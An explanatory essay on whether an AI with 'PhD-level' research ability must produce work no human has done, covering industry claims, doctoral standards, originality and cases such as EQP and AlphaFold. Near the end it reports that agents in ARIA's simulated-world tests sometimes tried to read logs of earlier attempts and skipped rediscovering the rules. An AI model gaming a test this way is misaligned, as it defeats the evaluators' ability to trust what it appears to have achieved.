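# Would an AI with PhD-level research ability do work no human has done?

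## What the claim says and where "PhD-level" comes from

A PhD, or doctorate, is a research degree: a university awards it to someone who has completed a piece of original research. Since 2024 the leaders of several artificial intelligence (AI) companies have described their systems, or the ones they expected to build next, as "PhD-level" or better. Put those two facts together and a conclusion seems to follow. If an AI really has the research ability of a person with a PhD, it must be producing knowledge that no human has produced. The argument has three steps:

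1. A PhD requires original work.
2. Original work is work that no one has done before.
3. Therefore an AI with PhD-level research ability does work that no human has done.

"Work that no human has done" can mean a correct finding that nobody had produced before, however easy or unimportant. It can also mean a finding that no human could have produced with realistic time and tools, which is a much stronger claim.

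Some people use the argument to withhold the label "PhD-level". One commenter in *What does "PhD-level" AI mean?*, a thread on a software developers' forum, wrote that a PhD requires new, verifiable knowledge, and that talk of a "PhD tag" could begin once an AI had produced a new proof or theory. Others accept the label and predict that discoveries will soon follow. When Elon Musk launched the chatbot Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, he called it "better than PhD level in every subject, no exceptions" on academic questions, according to PinkNews' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4 in the wake of Nazi controversy* (2025). He conceded that it had not yet discovered new physics, but thought this was "just a matter of time". Scientific American reported that he anticipated new technologies perhaps within the year, and possibly new physics by the end of 2026.

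Musk and the forum commenter disagree about AI, but both assume that an AI with PhD-level ability would produce new knowledge. If that is true, a company that demonstrates the ability can promise discoveries, and a sceptic who sees no discoveries can dismiss the test scores.

### The phrase from 2024 to 2026

An early and widely reported use came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, when she spoke at Dartmouth College's engineering school on 8 June 2024. According to a Digital Trends transcript, she said that GPT-3, one of OpenAI's earlier language models, had perhaps the intelligence of a toddler, that its successor GPT-4 had that of a smart high-schooler, and that next would come "Ph.D. intelligence for specific tasks". *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future* (Golec, 2024) reports that she expected this in the coming years.

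When the interviewer pressed OpenAI's CTO for a date, she answered "A year and a half, let's say", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*. A columnist in The Dartmouth (2024), the college's student newspaper, wished the interviewer had asked the more basic question of what reaching "PhD-level intelligence" means.

A partial answer came the next month from a leaked five-level scale that OpenAI had made for tracking its progress. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI showed the scale to its staff on 9 July 2024, and Bloomberg reported it two days later. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) listed the levels from the document that Bloomberg had reproduced. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, quoted a fuller description of level 2, which sets the standard as "a human with a doctorate-level education who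 doesn't have access to any tools".

| Level | Name | What a system at this level can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | Hold a conversation in ordinary language |
| 2 | Reasoners | Solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3 | Agents | Take actions for a user, over several days |
| 4 | Innovators | Help with invention |
| 5 | Organizations | Do the work of a whole organisation |

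An agent is generally an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code interpreter. OpenAI's leaders told staff that the company was at level 1 and close to level 2. On OpenAI's scale, a system could match a person with a doctorate at basic problem-solving and still be two levels below "innovators", the fourth level. Axios and Goldman describe that level as AI that can aid in invention, while PYMNTS describes it as AI that develops innovations itself.

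OpenAI tied the label "PhD-level" to benchmark results on 12 September 2024, when it released an early version of o1, a model trained to spend longer thinking before it answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. OpenAI (2024) announced that the next version of the model "performs similarly to PhD students" on hard benchmark tasks in physics, chemistry and biology. In a companion post that day, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company wrote that o1 "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy" on one of these benchmarks, GPQA. For the comparison, it had recruited experts with PhDs to answer the same questions.

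By March 2025 the label had spread from answering questions to doing research. Slashdot's *OpenAI Plots Charging $20,000 a Month For PhD-Level Agents* summarised a report in The Information, a technology publication, that OpenAI planned to sell agents at three prices. Agents for "high-income knowledge workers" would cost $2,000 a month, agents for software development $10,000, and PhD-level research agents $20,000. The report gave no test that an agent would have to pass to be sold at the top price.

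OpenAI's best-known use of the phrase dates from the launch of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, compared its models to levels of schooling, much as Murati had. He told reporters that talking to GPT-3 had felt like talking to a high school student and GPT-4 like a college student, while GPT-5 felt like "talking to an expert in any topic, like a PhD-level expert", according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. PBS reported that he promised "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything" at the livestreamed launch. OpenAI's written announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), opened with the milder "expert-level intelligence". Altman did not limit his claim to specific tasks, as Murati had limited her forecast.

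Altman gave a separate timetable for discovery in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, where he expected systems that can "figure out novel insights" to arrive in 2026. By October 2025 he thought the first signs had arrived, telling a conference in Dubai that GPT-5 was making "very small but real scientific breakthroughs", according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman says AI will be smarter than humans*.

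On 2 November 2026, at an energy conference in Abu Dhabi, he compared AI with the best scientists alive instead of people with PhDs. He said that AI had been "mostly not as smart as our smartest scientist" at the start of the year, and "now it's mostly smarter than them". The quotations come from Daily Sabah's *AI models smarter than brightest scientists*, which reported no measurement behind the comparison.

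In the same appearance, Altman said that OpenAI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems using 10,000 agents for about four days, according to The National's *‘No room for debate’ over human control of AI, says Sam Altman* (2026). These are a well-known set of open problems in mathematics, meaning questions that researchers have stated but to which no one has published an answer. The National cautioned that it was not immediately possible to verify the claim independently. Lean, a proof assistant, can help with such checks in mathematics. People or AI systems write a proof in it as code so that a computer can check every step.

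### Ridicule, objections and defences

In response to the GPT-5 launch, a blogger at FlowingData, a site about data and charts, joked that most people would rather have a diligent intern than a PhD-level assistant. The PhD-level assistant, the blogger wrote, would answer a question with more questions and come back five to seven years later with an answer that might be correct.

Carissa Véliz, of the Institute for Ethics in AI, told the BBC that the label might be "mostly marketing". She argued that AI systems were not yet really profitable and that companies feared the bubble would burst if they let the hype drop. A year earlier, Axios had warned that, in the five-level scale, "human-level problem solving" could be as hard to define as the "artificial general intelligence" it was supposed to clarify.

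Demis Hassabis, the Nobel laureate who heads Google DeepMind, objected on other grounds. In an episode of the All-In podcast that Shortform dates to 12 September 2025, he called talk of "PhD intelligences" nonsense. Tangermann's *CEO of DeepMind Points Out the Obvious* reported the remark under the heading "Duh" and a headline that accused OpenAI of lying, but Hassabis's own position was more moderate. He said the systems had "some capabilities that are PhD level" but not across the board, since chatbots could still fail at high-school mathematics or simple counting when a question was phrased in a certain way. He said they also lacked an ability he saw in great scientists, to spot a pattern in one subject and apply it in another. Hassabis runs a direct competitor of OpenAI, and Tangermann noted that Google's own models had similar faults at the time. His examples concern the chatbots of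 2025, so they are poor evidence about later ones, but the distinction between having some doctoral-level abilities and having all of them can still apply to later systems.

Claus Wilke, a biologist whose argument FlowingData quoted, came closest to the three-step argument. He thought a PhD takes tenacity rather than exceptional intelligence, and that an AI has tenacity for as long as somebody pays for the computing. But he thought AI lacked the ability to reason, to reflect on its own thinking and to keep an accurate mental model of a topic up to date. Above all, a researcher must cope with facts that few people have met or written about, because doctoral research happens at the edge of human knowledge.

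Those who defended the label mostly meant something narrower than discovery. OpenAI cautioned that o1's score did not show that the model was "more capable than a PhD in all respects", only that it did better on some problems that a person with a PhD should be able to solve. *What is "PhD-Level Intelligence"?* (2025), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, defined the phrase as the ability to understand a well-presented research paper or talk. One reader replied that the label was only slightly overblown. The reader wrote that the best models seemed as insightful as a good PhD student in any half-hour conversation, but could not work on a single problem for months.

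Some people also complain that the standard for machine intelligence keeps rising. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Deni Ellis Béchard reported a friend's view that most people in 1995 would have judged today's systems humanlike, maybe even superhuman. He also cited the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has argued that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever a machine meets the definition. Someone who agrees could see the demand for a discovery as another such change, although universities required original research from doctoral candidates long before anyone asked it of a machine.

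### Four meanings of "PhD-level"

Much of this quarrel is between people who use one phrase for different abilities. Four meanings recur.

"PhD-level" can mean *scoring like doctoral students on exams*, which is what OpenAI measured in September 2024. The examiners already have the answers, and they compare the system's score with that of people with doctoral training. On GPQA's hardest subset, o1 answered 77.3% of questions correctly at the first attempt, up from 50.6% for GPT-4o, the company's previous model. It also scored higher than the experts OpenAI had recruited.

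*Discussing current research.* Altman's "talking to an expert" fits this sense, as does the definition in the blog Computational Complexity. The blogger modelled the test on an oral exam common in PhD programmes, in which candidates answer questions about a list of papers they have been given. The blogger tried it on GPT-5, using two recent papers about Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network. One paper showed that the method was optimal and the other showed that it was not. GPT-5's answers were more technical than the blogger would have liked, but would probably have earned a pass.

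A reader of the same post proposed *producing a passable thesis under supervision* as the standard. A supervisor hands the system a paper and tells it to extend the main theorem to a further case. The system asks the clarifying questions a bright student might ask, then writes up the more general theorem. The reader would have accepted a minimum-effort thesis if respectable mathematics journals would publish the results. The finding has to be new, but a human chooses the question and points to the method.

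*Researching independently.* Here the system also makes the choices that the supervisor made in the previous case. Suppose someone gives an AI access to the literature on an infectious disease and no further instructions. It picks a question worth asking, finds a method, carries out the work over several months, notices when an approach has failed, and explains the result so that other researchers can check it. This system has more autonomy than the supervised thesis writer, meaning that it does more of the work without human choices, corrections or hints. Wilke had this kind of research in mind, and so, in part, did the blogger at Computational Complexity. In September 2025, before OpenAI announced its 2026 mathematical results, the blogger added that language models could not replace PhD students, having failed to get any of them to make real progress on open questions.

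The reported $20,000 research agent could fit either of the last two meanings, because the published summary of the plan did not specify how much supervision a customer would need to provide.

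## What a doctorate demands and what research ability consists of

Medieval European universities awarded doctorates in theology, law and medicine for advanced scholarship, after years of residence and a series of examinations, and did not require a dissertation. In the early nineteenth century German universities, with Berlin as the leading model, began to require a contribution to research and a dissertation as proof of it. Yale adopted the German degree in 1861, and British universities followed in 1917. A company that calls its AI "PhD-level" because of its exam scores is therefore using a standard closer to the medieval one than to the modern one.

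### Official standards

Britain has a national description of what every doctoral graduate must have shown. The UK Council for Graduate Education's guide *About Postgraduate Research* reproduces part of it. Candidates must demonstrate "the creation and interpretation of new knowledge, through original research or other advanced scholarship". The work must be good enough to pass peer review, deserve publication and "extend the forefront of the discipline". York St John University's *Learning Outcomes for the award of research degrees* includes another part, the general ability to "conceptualise, design and implement a project" that produces new knowledge, applications or understanding. A candidate therefore has to show this ability as well as hand in original work.

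In the Quality Assurance Agency's (QAA) guidance on British doctorates, the *Doctoral Degree Characteristics Statement* (2020), "original" has a fairly broad meaning. An original application of existing knowledge is enough, so a candidate need not invent a theory or a technique. The research also has to be original "as defined by the academic community into which the candidate wishes to be admitted", so in practice historians decide what is original in history.

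Universities expect doctoral candidates to have help. The University of Westminster's *What is a PhD* (2024) describes a thesis as something that "a capable, well-qualified and diligent student" can produce in three years of full-time study, with proper support and supervision. Almost by definition, a human can produce a result that meets this description. Under De Montfort University's *Academic standards*, the PhD recognises a supervised programme of research, but the student must also show the ability to do further research "without supervision".

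European standards are similar. The European University Association's Salzburg Principles of 2005 made advancing knowledge through original research the core of doctoral training. The Dublin descriptors describe what European graduates at each level can do. Under them, doctoral graduates have extended the frontier of knowledge with a substantial body of work, some of which deserves peer-reviewed publication.

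The United States has no national rule of this kind. *The Transition to Independent Research* (Lovitts, 2008) quotes the view of the US Council of Graduate Schools that doctoral training prepares a student for a lifetime of "creative scholarship and research", and that completing the dissertation "marks the transition from student to independent scholar".

### How examiners apply the standards

Examiners do not necessarily go by demanding official wording such as "extend the forefront of the discipline". For *It's a PhD, not a Nobel Prize*, Mullins and Kiley (2002) interviewed 30 academics at five Australian universities, each of whom had examined the equivalent of at least five research theses in the previous five years. Only a third took a university's own criteria into account when assessing a thesis. Most of them looked at the criteria for the format of the report and then trusted their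 own sense of the standard in their field. *What examiners do*, a later review of research on examining, says universities' criteria are vague about what counts as a contribution to a field and that examiners frequently ignore them.

Mullins and Kiley's interviewees had together examined more than 300 theses over 10 to 15 years and reported only 10 failures, or about 3%. One scientist explained that a good student with a good supervisor should never reach the point of failing. Most of the selection happens before examination, so the low failure rate does not prove that the standard is low. Supervisors hold back weak theses and are unlikely to send a poor one to a prominent examiner. Lovitts cites estimates that 15–25% of American doctoral students who reach the dissertation stage never finish.

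The interviews also indicate how much work a pass requires. Examiners in the sciences often wanted enough material for two to four good journal articles, whether or not the student had published any. A humanities examiner described theses that apply standard theories "in a rather pedestrian way" and added: "It's not wrong, and you can't fail it". The article takes its title from an examiner in mathematics or engineering, who called a PhD "three years of solid work, not a Nobel Prize". Mullins and Kiley also summarise Brigid Ballard's 1996 study of examiners' reports on successful theses, in which she found that examiners replaced originality, scholarship and the advancement of knowledge with the more modest expectations of "imagination", "competence" and "mastery".

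Barbara Lovitts, an American education researcher, later asked a much larger group about the standard directly. In 2003–04, she held focus groups with 276 academics from 74 departments at nine research universities. They worked in ten disciplines, ranging from mathematics and biology to English and philosophy, and had sat on about 9,890 dissertation committees in total. She asked them to describe dissertations at four levels of quality and to say what makes a contribution original and significant. In her book on the study, *Making the Implicit Explicit* (2007), Lovitts argued that universities should write their standards down. The table summarises the four levels from an article about the study, reposted online as *How to Grade a Dissertation* (2011).

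| Level | What the dissertation adds | How the student works |
|---|---|---|
| Outstanding | An important breakthrough, of a kind that professors see once or twice a decade at most | Mostly independently, often with a great adviser |
| Very good | An answer to the next question in a research programme, which expands the field's thinking without altering it | With drive and good technical skills |
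| Acceptable | Little: often a small, highly derivative extension of someone else's work | With coaching from an adviser, who often supplies the topic and ideas |
| Unacceptable | No new or relevant results | Usually without mastering professional standards |

Most dissertations these professors saw were "very good", the level they expected of most students. But an "acceptable" one earns the same degree. Committees judge a weaker dissertation mainly on whether the student worked hard, did the work they had proposed and showed competence. In experimental fields, otherwise good work can be judged "acceptable" when the experiments fail or find no effect. The professors said they rarely, if ever, failed anyone.

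Both studies record what professors say about their decisions, and neither compares those accounts with the theses. Mullins and Kiley's interviewees also thought inexperienced examiners were harsher, but the study included no inexperienced examiners. Still, the two groups worked in different countries and many disciplines, and both said a passing contribution can be quite small. They also described an enormous range among people with PhDs, from those who transformed a subfield to those whose adviser supplied the topic, suggested the ideas and edited the chapters. Calling an AI "PhD-level" therefore does not make clear which of these people it has matched.

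### What counts as original

Estelle Phillips and Derek Pugh, in their handbook *How to Get a PhD*, list many ways for a thesis to be original. Students can:

- collect data that nobody has collected before;
- apply a known technique in a new area;
- bring new evidence to an old question;
- give known material a new interpretation;
- try something in one country that researchers have tried only in others;
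- test somebody else's idea;
- carry out original work that their supervisor designed.

Phillips and Pugh even accept a single original observation in otherwise competent but unoriginal research. Few items on this list require unusual creativity. If one researcher has developed a way to measure loneliness among pensioners in Norway, another can use it on pensioners in Chile and produce a new result.

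Much doctoral work is of this kind. In *what is an original contribution*, Thomson (2015) writes that a PhD done alone most often offers "small variations" on research in a well-explored field. She describes how Nick Hopwood, at the end of his doctoral research, found a published thesis that asked almost the same question in almost the same words. His thesis still had something to add because his setting, sample and approach were different. Thomson also notes that replication, or repeating a study to see whether the result holds, has a firm place in some disciplines.

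A PhD requires original work, but the contribution can be modest. Some people argue that a PhD does not require unexpected new knowledge, and they are right that it need not be unexpected. None of the official standards requires a surprising result, and a student can graduate after confirming what everyone in the field suspected. The work does have to add something, however. Mullins and Kiley's examiners listed unoriginal work among the marks of a poor thesis, and Lovitts's focus groups said much the same about unacceptable ones. Even a successful replication adds information, because it shows that the finding holds with other participants or in another laboratory.

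### Five parts of research ability

A thesis is one product of research ability, which is the combined capacity to do five things:

1. *Choosing the question.* The researcher finds something that nobody has answered, that matters to other people in the field, and that is possible to answer with the time and equipment available. Mullins and Kiley's examiners wanted to see a "sensible, do-able question".
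2. *Finding a method.* The researcher works out what evidence or argument would answer the question, then picks a suitable technique or invents one. Historians told Lovitts about students who have a grand idea but no notion of which documents would support it.
3. *Carrying it out.* This means running the experiment, searching the archive or writing the proof, and solving the practical problems that come up on the way.
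4. *Judging the result.* The researcher checks whether the result is correct, whether it is new and whether it means what it appears to mean. Students who write unacceptable dissertations often misinterpret their results or oversell them.
5. *Explaining it.* Other researchers need an account that they can follow, check and use. Among the marks of a poor thesis, Mullins and Kiley's examiners included an author who cannot explain at the end what the argument was.

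Researchers seldom go through these steps once and in order. They may return to the method after a failed experiment, and an odd result may lead them to a better question than the one they started with.

A person can be good at some of these and bad at others. For her 2008 article, Lovitts held 14 focus groups with 55 professors at two American universities and asked which students struggle when they move from courses to research. Many of the students who struggled had straight As, and the professors did not think they lacked intelligence in the usual sense. One biologist suggested that getting an A in a course is "basically doing everything you are told to do", and that A students may find it harder to work out what to do without instructions. One biology student was very good at following steps A, B and C but hated being asked what might come after A, and dropped out. A psychology student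 with excellent grades and a national fellowship could not solve practical problems in the laboratory. Other people eventually solved them for her, and she got her PhD.

But the professors called the ability to find ideas on one's own a "very powerful predictor" of a good dissertation and of later research. An economist remembered a student with unremarkable course results who walked into his office and proposed that a concept from the economist's course could solve a puzzle in international economics that the economist hadn't known existed.

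This evidence consists of professors' anecdotes about students they remembered, so it cannot establish how often students' grades don't match their research ability. One economics department studied what predicted the quality of its dissertations. The best predictor was the mathematical score on the GRE, a standard admissions test, but it explained only a very small part of the difference between students. This is partly to be expected, because a selective department admits few people with low scores, so its students' scores differ little. Lovitts's professors also said that students who never made the transition often failed courses or qualifying exams. Exam ability seems to be necessary for research but not enough.

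Examiners have to estimate all five parts from a single thesis. Mullins and Kiley concluded that examiners look for the potential to become an independent researcher and do not expect the student to be one already. Most of the examiners outside the humanities thought an oral examination was useful for clearing up doubts about a thesis. Examiners also worry about theses from famous laboratories, because the supervisor and colleagues may have "carried" the student. They would have the same problem with an impressive thesis from an AI, because they could not tell from the text alone who chose the question or how many times a person had corrected the work.

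### Talking about a field and adding to it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish *interactional expertise*, the ability to talk competently about a field with the people who work in it, from *contributory expertise*, the ability to do that work and add to it. People usually gain interactional expertise by talking with specialists for a long time, and Collins and Evans argue that they can gain it without ever practising the specialists' skills.

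Collins tested this on himself. He had spent decades studying physicists who search for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space and time, without doing their research. In a test that *Nature* reported in 2006, he and a gravitational-wave physicist separately answered questions about the field, and nine other researchers in the field read both sets of answers. Seven could not tell which answers came from the physicist, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist. The test was small, with only one sociologist, but it shows that a person can talk about a field like a specialist without being able to do the specialist's job.

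An AI that discusses current research well has shown interactional expertise. This includes much of the ability to explain a result and some of the ability to judge one, since scientists often discuss whether a colleague's finding is believable. It is weaker evidence that the AI can choose a good question or carry out a study.

One reason for the gap is *tacit knowledge*, which people use but cannot fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". In research it includes knowing how a healthy cell culture looks, which odd reading is probably a loose cable, and when a line of argument is not worth pursuing for another month. In the early 1970s Collins studied British laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser. He found that none succeeded using only published articles, and that the teams that succeeded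 had been in contact with people who had already built one.

Examiners use tacit knowledge too. The professors in Lovitts's study often said of outstanding dissertations that "you know it when you see it". Sara Delamont and her colleagues interviewed 15 British examiners, who cited criteria such as "coherence" and "meaty". Mullins and Kiley report that Delamont's team concluded that the examiner's real job is to judge whether a student has mastered the right "indeterminate skills".

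How much of this knowledge has to stay tacit is disputed. When Lovitts pressed her professors to spell out their standards, they did, and they largely agreed across disciplines, so experts can describe at least some of what they call indescribable. The answer probably also depends on the subject. A mathematician's finished work is text, which an AI can produce directly, but a chemist has to get a reaction to work in a flask, and much of the know-how for that is manual and visual and may never have been written down.

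A doctorate also certifies expertise in a small area. The economist whose student solved the international puzzle had never heard of it, and the specialists in international economics knew little about the concept that solved it, though they all worked in the same discipline. One of Mullins and Kiley's examiners worked in a branch of science with so few qualified examiners that Australian universities had little choice of whom to ask. Outside their own topic, people with PhDs may know little more than a good undergraduate, and sometimes less, because they have forgotten their courses. No human is the "PhD-level expert in anything" that Altman promised at the launch of GPT-5. A chatbot that can discuss every subject has far more breadth than anyone with a doctorate, but it may lack that person's ability to contribute to one narrow area.

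### An ordinary thesis

Michigan State University's *HALE Dissertation Abstracts*, a collection from a doctoral programme in education, includes a study of people who had recently started careers in student affairs, the part of a university that looks after students outside the classroom. The author tested whether the way they separate work from private life is related to their job satisfaction and their intention to leave. Questionnaires already existed for all three, one from 2012, another from 2013 and, for job satisfaction, a 1998 abridgement of a set from 1951. The author surveyed members of three professional associations electronically, received 287 usable responses and compared groups using ANCOVA, a standard statistical method that adjusts averages for other differences between the groups. Some differences were statistically significant.

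The study used questionnaires and statistical methods that other researchers had developed. Its new contribution was the data from these 287 people, including how the three measures were related among them. Many trained social scientists could have done the same study in about a year if they had thought it worth doing and could reach the members.

The study required all five parts of research ability, though none required genius. The student or the adviser had to notice that early-career staff in this profession were worth asking about, and the abstract doesn't make clear which of them did. Someone had to choose questionnaires that measured the right things and then persuade busy people to fill them in. Judging the result takes care, because people who responded may differ from those who didn't. A survey taken at one time also cannot show whether bringing work home makes people unhappy with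 their jobs or whether unhappy people manage their time differently. Finally, the student had to explain the work to a committee.

If the training worked, the author can now plan a similar survey of junior nurses or new teachers without a supervisor, choose suitable questionnaires, notice when too few people have replied, and find weaknesses in other people's surveys. With more practice, the author might develop a new questionnaire. The degree is no evidence that the author could run a chemistry experiment or prove a theorem, and it would not qualify them to examine a thesis on the history of medieval universities, though that is also research on higher education.

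## Whether the conclusion follows from the definition

As universities use the words, a PhD requires original work, and original work is work that no one has done before, so both premises of the three-step argument are true. But the conclusion is about what an AI with PhD-level research ability does, and having that ability is different from having met the requirements for the degree.

Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "PhD-level" means. If it means scoring like doctoral students on exams, or discussing current research, the conclusion does not follow, because neither requires original work. If it means that a system has already produced a passable thesis under supervision, the conclusion is true by definition, since a thesis with nothing new would not pass. If it means that a system is able to research independently, the answer is less clear, because the system might never use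 that ability.

### New results and results beyond human reach

"Work that no human has done" covers any new result, and every passing thesis contains one. The student-affairs survey did, although many other people could have produced that result. Leaving aside students who hand the hard part to an AI, no human's thesis contains a result beyond human reach, meaning one that nobody could have produced with realistic time and tools.

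The argument therefore supports only the weaker reading, and the comparison with people who have PhDs counts slightly against the stronger one. If an AI's research ability only equals theirs, some person could have found anything it can find. To go further, it would need another advantage, such as speed or a large number of copies. The 10,000 agents Altman described would have done about 110 years of work in four days, even if each worked no faster than a person. A large enough team of mathematicians could match that, although one mathematician could not.

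Showing that a result was beyond human reach is also hard, because it depends on what people would have done without the AI. In early 2026 the Harvard physicist Andrew Strominger was stuck on a problem about gluons, the particles that hold the atomic nucleus together, and took it to OpenAI. One of the company's models proposed an answer, and another proved it after running for 12 hours. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), Strominger thought the physicists might have found "a clever trick the next day", or might never have solved it. If an expert who worked on the problem can't tell, outsiders are unlikely to do better by counting the years it had been open.

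A result that nobody understands may still be one that a human could have found. The physicist Mario Krenn expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can no longer understand, according to 72news.ru's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of an excerpt from a book by the science journalist Grace Huckins. Krenn hopes that other tools, perhaps AI systems, will break such solutions into manageable pieces.

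Chess provides some evidence that this can work. The AI system AlphaZero plays chess far better than any person. Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, identified several concepts in it that were new to human players and showed grandmasters positions in which AlphaZero had used them. The grandmasters then solved more puzzles correctly, and their comments suggested that they partly understood the ideas. Kim accepts that chess puzzles have no obvious equivalent in science, where researchers also have to explain a method to their colleagues.

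Musk's "new physics" and the forum commenter's "new proof or theory" probably lie between a trivial new result and one beyond human reach. Musk and the commenter both wanted something important. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025), a commentary from an American research organisation, says that producing a correct new result is not very difficult, because a person can link several well-known facts in a simple chain. Finding an interesting and important result is hard, and researchers' views of what is important depend partly on taste and fashion. Universities can award a doctorate for a small contribution, so meeting the definition of a doctorate does not guarantee important discoveries.

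### New to its maker and new in history

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden separates two senses of "new" that are easy to confuse here. A surprising and valuable idea is *psychologically creative* if it is new to the person who has it, and *historically creative* if, so far as we know, nobody else has had it before. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* but compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare wrote it first, but the girl has still been imaginative, unless somebody fed her the key ideas in conversation.

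Universities require doctoral work to be new to the world (historical novelty), but being new to the student (psychological novelty) is better evidence of ability. Suppose two students independently prove the same theorem, and one publishes a month before the other finishes. The slower student may now need to add something to the thesis, even though both have shown the same ability.

It is harder to know what is new to a language model, because its enormous training data may contain an idea in some obscure document, much as the girl might have heard the key ideas from someone else. Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, argue that Boden's distinction "is collapsing" for language models. As models take in more of what people have written, fewer ideas are new to the model but already known to humanity. This is plausible for well-known results, but less so for recent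 or unpublished ones. *CreativeBench* (2026), a benchmark for machine creativity, notes that a model's training data is fixed and so cannot fully reflect the latest developments in human knowledge.

Both papers measure what is new to the model, because it is so hard to check whether anyone has done something before. In *CreativeBench*, a correct solution counts as more novel the further it is from the model's usual answer. Albalak and colleagues make an exception for known open problems whose solutions people can verify, such as mathematical conjectures.

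### Having an ability and using it

Imagine a company has an AI that can do independent research but uses it only to mark undergraduate homework. The AI produces no new results, because every problem it sees already has a solution. A professor who spent a year marking would not produce any either, and nobody would conclude that they had lost the ability to do research.

Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, the underlying capacity, from *performance*, how someone uses it on a particular occasion. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky and applies it to AI. Passing or failing one test does not prove whether someone has the capacity. A child may fail a test of whether she understands other people's beliefs because the wording confused her, and a language model may fail it because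 it cannot answer in the required format. The obstacles are larger in research, where an AI may have no laboratory, its users may stop it after an hour, or nobody may read what it writes.

At an AI summit in New Delhi in early 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed giving an AI all human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein reached in 1915. El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026) reports that he expects a system to pass within the next decade. A version with a cutoff just before 1905 would test whether it could discover special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory of space and time. A model that passed either test would have shown far more ability than a doctorate requires, but it would have added nothing to human knowledge, because physicists have had both theories for more than a century. So an AI could have the ability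 without producing a new result, and this is true even if nobody ever builds a model that passes.

People have started to build models of this kind. GPT-1905 has 3.29 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and its developers trained it on English books and newspapers published before 1905. A larger model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on text published before 1931. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes talkie's developers asking whether such models can invent things that came after their cutoff, including general relativity.

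These models are small and learned from much less text than leading models do, so a failure would reveal little. A success would be hard to interpret too, because later knowledge can leak into the training text. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that information about the Second World War and the United Nations got into talkie's training text despite a filter. For example, a 1960 edition of a 1925 book may include a new preface. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check for such leaks, in which researchers ask a model about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. If the model correctly recalls an event from after its cutoff, later knowledge has leaked in.

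Even with perfectly clean text, the experimenters could give away too much. If they ask a model to reconcile Newton's theory of gravity with special relativity, they have already chosen the question, which was part of Einstein's achievement.

Another way to avoid leaks is to invent the laws of nature. *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), introduces tests in which AI agents have to work out the hidden rules of a simulated world. An agent that succeeds has shown part of research ability, but the rules it finds apply only in the simulation. ARIA found in early runs that when logs of previous attempts were visible, agents sometimes tried to read them instead of rediscovering the rules.

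### New results without research ability

New results can also come from systems that have no general research ability. The product of 167,383 and 426,397 is 71,371,609,051. There are about 405 billion pairs of six-digit numbers, so quite possibly nobody had written down this product before. A spreadsheet can calculate it and millions of others, but nobody would say the spreadsheet does research.

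*Creativity identified with transformation* quotes a passage in which Boden calls an idea "merely novel" if the rules that produce familiar ideas can also produce it, and genuinely original if they cannot. The product above is merely novel, because it follows from the same rules as 7 × 8. But Boden's standard for genuine originality would be too strict for doctorates, since many theses apply established methods to new material. The student-affairs survey differs from the multiplication because it took judgement to see that the survey was worth doing, to choose suitable questionnaires and to interpret the answers.

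More impressive results have come from narrow systems as well. In the 1930s the mathematician Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations were enough to define a Boolean algebra, which is the algebra of "and", "or" and "not" that engineers use to design digital circuits. Two of the equations let people reorder and regroup elements that they combine with "or". The third was his own:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

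Here + stands for "or" and n for "not". Every Boolean algebra satisfies all three equations. The Robbins conjecture was that anything satisfying the three equations is also a Boolean algebra. Alfred Tarski, one of the leading logicians of the twentieth century, worked on the problem without solving it.

In 1996 William McCune, of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, gave the problem to EQP, a program he had written to derive equations from other equations. EQP repeatedly substitutes one equation into another, simplifies the result and keeps what is useful. It found a proof after about eight days. Mathematicians had failed to solve the problem for about sixty years, but EQP supplied only one of the five parts of research ability, carrying out the work. Robbins had asked the question, and another mathematician, Steve Winker, had already shown that proving a simpler statement would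 be enough. McCune chose the search settings and explained the result. EQP could not have suggested a second problem or done any work in biology.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for biology, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Researchers had long determined these shapes by experiment, which could take a doctoral student years for a single protein. AlphaFold's developers have published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. At three years of a student's work each, determining that many shapes by experiment would take more than 600 million years of work. RAND credits AlphaFold with a huge breakthrough, but groups it with AI systems that solved extremely difficult, well-understood computational problems. People chose the problem and supplied the known structures that the system learned from.

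AlphaFold's individual predictions are within human reach, since laboratories can determine many of the protein shapes, and some of the predictions are wrong. But the whole collection is arguably beyond human reach, as long as "realistic tools" excludes AlphaFold itself. If so, producing a result beyond human reach does not prove that a system has research ability, because it can do so by performing one task on an enormous scale.

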